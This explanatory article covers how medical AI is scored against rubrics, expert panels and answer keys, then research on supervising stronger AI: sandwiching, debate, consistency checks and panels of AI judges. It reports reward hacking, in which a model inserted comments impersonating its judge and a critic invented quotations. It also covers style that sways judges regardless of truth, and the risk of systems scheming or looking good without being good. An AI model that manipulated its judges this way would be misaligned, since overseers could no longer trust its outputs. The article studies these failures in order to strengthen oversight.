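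MIRA's accuracy also varied by disease. It was right in 98.6% of appendicitis cases, where surgeons usually remove the appendix and a pathologist can examine it. It was right in 72.4% of pneumonia cases, which doctors often diagnose from symptoms and an X-ray without further proof. Pneumonia may be harder to recognize, but some of MIRA's apparent errors may also be mistakes in the record.

### Bigger leads where opinion sets the answer

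The size of the AI's lead differs greatly between these tests:

| Test | What set the right answer | AI | Physicians | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, emergency patients at admission | Full record, including follow-up | 81.6% | 78.9% | 3 |
| MIRA, emergency cases | Diagnosis documented in the record | 87.8% | 78.1% | 10 |
| o1, emergency patients at triage | Full record, including follow-up | 67.1% | 55.3% | 12 |
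| AMIE, first diagnosis | The disease written into the scenario | 78% | 66% | 12 |
| AMIE, plan after the first visit | Specialists' opinions | 95% | 72% | 23 |
| o1, treatment decisions | Experts' rubric | 89% | 34% | 55 |
| o1, perfect scores for written reasoning | Scale for documenting reasoning | 97.5% | 35% | 62.5 |

In this table, the language models lead by 12 points or less where the patient's or scenario's disease determined the correct answer, and by 23 points or more where opinion or a rubric did. The tasks differ in other ways, so the models may really be further ahead at planning treatment than at diagnosis. But we would also expect this pattern if graders and rubrics reward qualities that have little to do with being right, such as thoroughness and clear explanation.

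An answer usually earns points for each rubric item it mentions. Suppose the rubric for a case lists ten sensible steps. A physician who writes down the three that matter most gets 30%, and a model that fills a page and covers nine gets 90%, though the patient might receive the same treatment from both. The physicians in the treatment experiment scored 34% on rubrics that other physicians had written, probably partly because practicing doctors manage such cases badly and partly because they don't write down everything they would do.

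### What a rubric cannot reward

OpenAI's HealthBench applies rubrics on a much larger scale, with 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria that physicians wrote for them. A language model checks each response against the criteria. HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks chosen from 15,079 candidate conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. Physicians wrote the criteria for each task, and other physicians reviewed and adjudicated them.

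Such tests are good at catching known mistakes, such as failing to send someone with signs of a stroke to hospital. But a response can't earn points for anything the physicians didn't think of, and it loses points for leaving out advice they wrongly believed in. Suppose the criteria for one conversation are worth 20 points, and five of those points are for recommending a drug that doesn't work. A system that knows this and leaves the drug out can score at most 75%, while one that shares the physicians' mistake can score 100%. Adjudication makes the criteria more consistent, but most of these conversations have no known outcome to check them against.

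Physicians also have only part of the knowledge in a hospital. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* reports that computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues argue that medical tests for AI leave out what nurses and other staff would contribute. For example, a nurse may know that a patient can't swallow tablets, which would make an otherwise sound treatment plan useless.

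In NOHARM, a test based on 100 real consultations, specialists rate how helpful or harmful each of 4,249 possible actions would be, with an average of three ratings per action. According to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, the recommendations of 31 language models had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and performance on NOHARM correlated only moderately with scores on other tests. A high score for medical knowledge is therefore a poor guide to safety, at least as specialists judge it.

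### When a correct minority answer loses marks

Script concordance tests measure reasoning under uncertainty and explicitly score answers against the opinions of a panel. Each question presents a case with a possible diagnosis, adds new information, and asks how much more or less likely the diagnosis has become. An answer earns marks in proportion to how many panel members chose it, and the most popular answer earns full marks.

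For example, a doctor suspects a heart attack in a patient with chest pain, then learns that the pain eased after an antacid. Ten experts answer as follows:

| Effect on the likelihood of a heart attack | Experts choosing it | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Much less likely | 1 | 0.17 |
| Less likely | 6 | 1 |
| No change | 3 | 0.50 |
| More likely | 0 | 0 |
| Much more likely | 0 | 0 |

Suppose research has shown that relief from an antacid does not help rule out a heart attack. "No change" is the correct answer, but it gets only half marks. If none of the ten experts had known about the research, that answer would have got no marks.

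An average member of this panel would score 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 77%. A model that always predicts the most popular answer would score 100% and appear to beat the experts by 23 points, even though it repeats the majority's mistake. A model that gave the correct answer would appear to be 27 points worse than the experts.

Experts often disagree about how much weight a new fact deserves, so giving partial credit is fairer than accepting only one answer. The method can show that a model reasons very differently from experienced clinicians. SCT-Bench, a collection of 750 such questions from ten international datasets, has exposed this kind of weakness. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that a system with near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions may still do poorly on SCT-Bench.

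### Blinded preference for an AI's heart measurements

Researchers can do without a rubric by asking doctors which of two answers they prefer, without telling them which came from a machine. *Blinded, Randomized Trial of Sonographer Versus AI Cardiac Function Assessment* (He et al., 2023) did something similar. Cardiologists often measure how well the heart pumps by its ejection fraction, the percentage of blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. Normally, a technician called a sonographer makes an initial estimate from an ultrasound scan, and a cardiologist reviews it. In the trial, a random half of the initial estimates came from an AI system, and the cardiologists didn't know which.

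The main outcome was how often the cardiologist changed the initial estimate by more than five percentage points, which happened for 16.8% of the AI's estimates and 27.2% of the sonographers'. The trial covered almost 3,500 scans, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. A general liking for or distrust of AI can't explain it either, because the cardiologist was blinded.

However, the result shows only that the AI's estimates were closer to the values cardiologists would approve. Suppose a patient's true ejection fraction is 50%, but cardiologists tend to read this kind of scan six points too high. If a sonographer reports 50%, the cardiologist will correct it to 56%, which counts as a substantial change. If an AI system that has learned from cardiologists' measurements reports 56%, the cardiologist will leave it unchanged. Cardiologists may also lean toward whatever estimate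 they are shown.

He and colleagues addressed this second problem by comparing the final estimates with cardiologists' earlier estimates for the same scans. The average difference was 6.3 points when the new assessment started from the AI's estimate and 7.2 when it started from a sonographer's. The AI seems to have made cardiologists' readings more consistent with one another. To find out whether the readings were also more accurate, researchers would need another measurement, such as an MRI scan of the heart.

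The same reasoning applies to the specialists who preferred AMIE's plans. Blinding hides who wrote a plan, but if AMIE's answers are longer and more polished, specialists can still prefer them for that reason. The emergency experiment with o1 controlled for length and style better, because the graders saw only lists of diseases.

### Curated cases and chosen opponents

Critics often object that tests use cases doctors have already tidied up. A published case contains little beyond the clues needed to solve it, whereas a real patient may forget to mention the most important symptom. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes studies in which models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions, cope with missing information or revise a decision. In another experiment, researchers changed multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer became "none of the other answers". The medical reasoning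 stayed the same, but the accuracy of leading models fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third.

The emergency patients are the best reply to this objection. A comment in Smithsonian Magazine that the model works with "messy real-world data" is fair in that nobody rewrote those records for a test. The model's lead was also largest at triage, where the records contained the least information. But a nurse had already asked the questions, decided what to write down and recorded a presumptive diagnosis. The model never had to notice that a patient looked gray or was hiding something, and the physicians who competed with it had no chance to use that skill. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only text.

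The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of cases. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a Microsoft system that combines several AI agents scored 85.5% on complex published cases, while unaided physicians scored 20%. That lead is larger than any in the table above, although the right answers were published diagnoses. But doctors facing a baffling case normally look things up, ask colleagues and refer the patient to a specialist. In another study of difficult published cases, 20 internists had the right diagnosis among their first ten suggestions in 44.4% of cases. The scoring rules differed, but physicians' results clearly depend heavily on the task they are given and the help they are allowed.

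Other comparisons also put physicians at a disadvantage. The physicians compared with AMIE had to treat patients by text chat, which they were not used to. The emergency experiment compared o1 with internists, not emergency physicians. These studies therefore mostly support the claim that a system is better than individual physicians working under its conditions, not that it is better than a panel or experts with full information.

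Both o1 and the models behind MIRA and AMIE were out of date by the time the results appeared in journals. Newer systems would probably score higher, but they would also reach the limits of these tests sooner. On the written-reasoning scale, o1-preview already had a perfect score on 78 of its 80 answers, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

The supplement to the *Nature Medicine* comment reviews eight studies of this kind and concludes that they do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care. Brodeur and colleagues likewise call for prospective trials. If a hospital randomly chose which patients' doctors received an AI's second opinion, researchers could count deaths, return visits and late diagnoses. This trial would measure how much the AI helps doctors, not whether it outperforms them, but researchers could count deaths without needing a panel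 to decide which opinion was right.

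## What this means for supervising systems stronger than their supervisors

A hospital can count deaths once a trial is over, but the people who train and supervise an AI system have to judge its answers long before they can see any such outcome. If they reward the system for agreeing with them, it can get more reward by copying their mistakes than by being right, just as a diagnostic system can score higher by copying its panel.

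Supervisors can ask for reasons as well as answers, but if they don't know the answer themselves, they may be unable to tell a better one from a wrong one backed by a good argument. Training can make this harder. According to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people who rate language models' responses often favor flattering or persuasive ones over truthful ones. Training on such ratings can therefore make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

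Diagnostic AI is less exposed to both problems. Independent evidence of the correct diagnosis often becomes available later, as it did in the UK breast screening study, so researchers can eventually correct a supervisor's verdict. Developers also usually train image-reading systems to predict a fixed label rather than to persuade a reader, and an output such as "nodule present, 83%" leaves little room for persuasion. There is much more room for it when language models write out diagnoses and treatment plans.

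### Sandwiching and the borrowed panel

Scalable oversight is the general problem of how to supervise AI systems reliably even when they outperform their supervisors. It is hard to study because if nobody can check the answers, nobody can tell whether the supervision worked. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed choosing tasks where a model is already better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts supervise the model without expert help, and experts then check the result. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

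Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has learned from much medical research, but also from debunked studies and social media posts. People with no clinical training would try to get only sound advice from it, without consulting clinicians or textbooks, and clinicians would then judge how well they did.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialized exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to consult. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

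| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. They asked it for individual facts before asking for an answer, distrusted its long chains of reasoning, and restarted the conversation to see whether its answers would contradict each other.

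The result is encouraging but is based on only eight people. Bowman and colleagues had hired ten and left out the best unaided performer on each task, because both beat the model and so didn't fit the design. Including them would have raised unaided accuracy to about 63% on the exam questions and 57% on the stories. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no supervisor of a superhuman system could. And they were overconfident at the top of the scale. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

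Sandwiching works as an experiment because it can use a panel of experts stronger than the model. The experts, or their answer key, serve the same purpose as the correct labels in weak-to-strong generalization experiments. When no human is stronger than the model, no such panel exists, and supervisors have to assume that a method that worked on weaker models will work on this one. That assumption can fail. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which each judge heard advice from a single AI system. The stronger the adviser, the more often judges agreed with it, and the less accurate they became.

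### Debate before a weaker judge

A better adviser can make a judge less accurate because experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer to defend half the time. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* mentions an AI judge that believed its lone adviser about 90% of the time. Such a judge is right in about 90% of cases when the adviser defends the right answer and about 10% when it defends the wrong one. Its average accuracy is therefore about 50%, the same as chance.

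Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human or a weaker AI picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument, because the opponent gains by pointing it out. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

In early debate experiments, the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, so the judge might have benefited simply from being shown quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge see everything. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the first model defended its solution to the judge without a critic. The judge's score was the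 average of two F1 values, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones.

| Problems | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0, or 7.3 with simpler instructions |
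| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4, possibly chance |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, possibly chance |

Debate helped mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues argue that it works only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken. This explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is based on only five pairings and needs testing on others. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which the same researchers updated in June 2026, adds a mathematics task and says the judge must be above a certain level of ability.

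A single critique was enough for nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

### Training a model to win debates

These debaters had not been trained to win. If developers used a judge's verdicts as rewards, a model could learn to do whatever sways the judge, a failure known as reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using mathematics problems with known answers. They used the answers to measure accuracy but not to give rewards. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions of a stronger one.

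Without a critic, the stronger model learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which was rewarded more the less the judge believed the solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer.

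Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap, or (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6), by the formula used for weak-to-strong generalization. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy not collapsing afterward. This matters because, without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

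But the critic also learned tricks. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit its critiques to 150 words or fewer. They think debate training teaches players to manipulate the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. Allowing a reply partly made up for this. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because its rewards encouraged the opposite.

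It isn't settled whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, then favored those that a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems, stricter selection raised the judge's ratings but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this, and also selecting for the most effective critiques made no clear difference. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary trials that untrained critics gave no benefit. The results may conflict because selecting among a few dozen answers puts much less pressure on a judge than a long training run does.

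### Human judges

Debate also has to work with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Among people who questioned a single adviser instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

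The title claims more than these figures support. Participants started below 50% accuracy, so part of their gain only brought them up to chance. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people chose correctly after a debate, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The difference in final accuracy between the debate and single-adviser groups could also easily be due to chance. Pooling votes gave a larger gain, with the majority of a small group right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterward.

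AI judges had mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9% (possibly by chance), and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Elasky and colleagues found gains, possibly because a judge can test a program or a logic puzzle step by step. The judges in Carro and colleagues' study couldn't work out the history of supersonic flight from a transcript, so they had to decide which debater to believe.

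Liu and colleagues tested how easily style can sway that decision. They wrote debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories, with one side arguing for the real culprit and the other for an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches, using professional jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing designed to stick. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

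An evenly torn judge would therefore pick the rewritten side about 59% of the time. None of the four techniques had a significant effect on its own, and the researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less. But training a debater to win would also select for whatever sways judges.

### Contradictions that prove an error

Supervisors can sometimes catch a mistake without knowing the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ask a model several related questions whose true answers must be consistent with each other. If the model's answers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong.

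One of their questions is whether women will make up more than half of the US Senate in 2035. Suppose a model says 30%. Asked separately whether women will make up half or less, it says 45%. One of the two must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, and these add up to 75%. The size of the violation is

|0.30 − (1 − 0.45)| = 0.25

The first answer might be right and the second 25 points too low, or the reverse, or both might be wrong. Whatever the true probability is, at least one answer is off by 12.5 points or more, and the check can establish this before the outcome is known.

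Fluri and colleagues counted a violation above 0.2 as strong. They also tested whether rewording a question changed the forecast, whether forecasts of quantities that can only move one way, such as a world record, did so, and whether conditional probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule. These are the shares of strong violations:

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite questions | 52.6% | 10.9% |
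| Reworded questions | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are now old, so the table illustrates the method better than it describes current systems. The chess results are more relevant to superhuman AI, because the program tested, Leela Chess Zero, already played far better than any person. When a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation of the game. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in about 200 of 400,000 such tests. In another position, its estimate of a player's chance of winning fell from 68% to zero after the player made the move Leela had recommended, an inconsistency that even an amateur could see was wrong.

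The same idea would work on the earlier example of a reader who discounts heart size too much when patients are lying down. If a hospital X-rayed the same patient standing up and then lying down within an hour, the heart could not have had time to shrink. A system with that reader's habit might answer "enlarged" and then "normal", and the contradiction would reveal a mistake that every reader on the panel shared. But a system that called both images normal would pass, even if the heart were enlarged. Likewise, a forecaster who says 30% and 70% about the Senate passes the test even when the true probability is 5%.

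Passing some checks is also weak evidence that a model will pass others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations on that check fell to 2.9%, but strong violations on the rewording check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who trained a model to pass a known set of checks could end up with one that is consistent only on those.

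### Panels of AI judges

If human supervisors are too slow or too weak, developers can use several AI models as a panel. As with human readers, its value depends on whether the members make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. They estimate that the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula gives the same result:

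effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

Here n is the number of judges and r is the correlation. With 100 judges, the effective number would be 4.6, and it would stay below 4.8 however many were added. Hossain and colleagues found still stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, even when different companies had made those judges.

A correlation of 0.21 sounds harmless, but it can do a lot of damage to a vote. Take nine judges who are each right on 80% of yes/no questions, and suppose the whole correlation comes from questions that fool all of them. About a quarter of each judge's errors are then common to the panel:

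| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine is right | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Limit for a very large panel | 100% | 95.0% |
| Unanimous verdict is wrong | About 1 in 260,000 | About 1 in 5 |

The last row is extreme because the example has no easy questions, on which real judges would agree and be right. But it shows why a unanimous panel of AI judges can be much weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain and colleagues add that the pattern of shared errors matters as well as the average, because mistakes shared by most judges and mistakes limited to a few require different voting methods. They recommend using examples with trusted answers to choose the method, which again requires a source of truth outside the panel.

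Experiments with actual panels are consistent with this. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-judge juries that can be formed from five small language models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement when they enlarged AI panels from three judges to seven. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge that alone had the right answer changed it during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Mixing models from different companies reversed this pattern, though with three judges the reversal may be due to chance.

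Using a different kind of judge doesn't guarantee different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge and found that their errors were correlated too. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Shared mistakes could explain this, but so could wrong human labels, and the paper names disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause.

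Similar errors can also inflate the scores that AI judges give to other models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

### Where proof can correct the answer key

When an AI disagrees with experts in mathematics, people can check which is right, which they usually can't do in medicine. The research organization Epoch AI tests AI systems on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them thoroughly before any scores changed. The corrected version, released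 on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Of the original 350 problems, 135 were corrected and 12 removed, according to systems-analysis.ru.

If all those errors had made the stored answers wrong, a system that solved every problem correctly would have scored at most 58% on the old version. Some errors may have been in the wording instead, so the maximum score was probably higher. Even so, the experts had been wrong far more often than the test's users would have assumed.

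The mathematicians didn't need to be better than the AI to correct the answer key. When a system's answer differs from the stored one, the system can supply a derivation that a mathematician can follow even if they couldn't have found it. The experts can then change the key based on the argument, whoever made it. A radiologist who disagrees with a panel's reading of mild edema can't offer a comparable derivation, and a latent class model can only estimate from the pattern of answers who is probably right.

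### Can supervision keep up?

People may be able to supervise systems stronger than themselves because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A computer can take years to find the two factors of a large number, but only seconds to check them by multiplying. Experiments by Elasky and colleagues give some support for this. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one logic problem in eight, yet with a critic's help it became much better at judging a stronger model's solutions. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that developers could use each generation of models to judge the next, so the judge would be only slightly weaker than the system it supervises.

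That plan would use judges that closely resemble the systems they grade, and the evidence on shared errors is most worrying for such judges. Checking can also be harder than it sounds. Kenton and colleagues point out that a flawed argument may still reach the right answer, so a judge who finds a flaw may still have to solve the problem. They also used the true answers to train critics in two ways. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect learned to do so accurately, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly.

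The more basic objection is that many decisions have no proof or outcome that shows whether they were right. A comment on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* argues that the most likely failure is a system "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". A CT scan can show whether a suspected nodule exists, so a hospital can check whether a system that disagrees with its radiologists is right. Treatment plans are harder to check. Randomized trials can compare policies across many patients, but they can't show which plan was best for one person, and nobody can run such a trial on a decision that a government or company will make only once. All the debate experiments described here used questions with known answers, so they can't show how well debate works when the answer is unknown.

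One response is to stop trying to check each answer. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing almost all of the work of managing AI risks to AI systems, including developing their successors. It argues that this is safest with systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, and that these systems must not be scheming against people and must be good at the most important tasks. People would still have to judge whether a system met those conditions before handing over the work, without a stronger panel to check.
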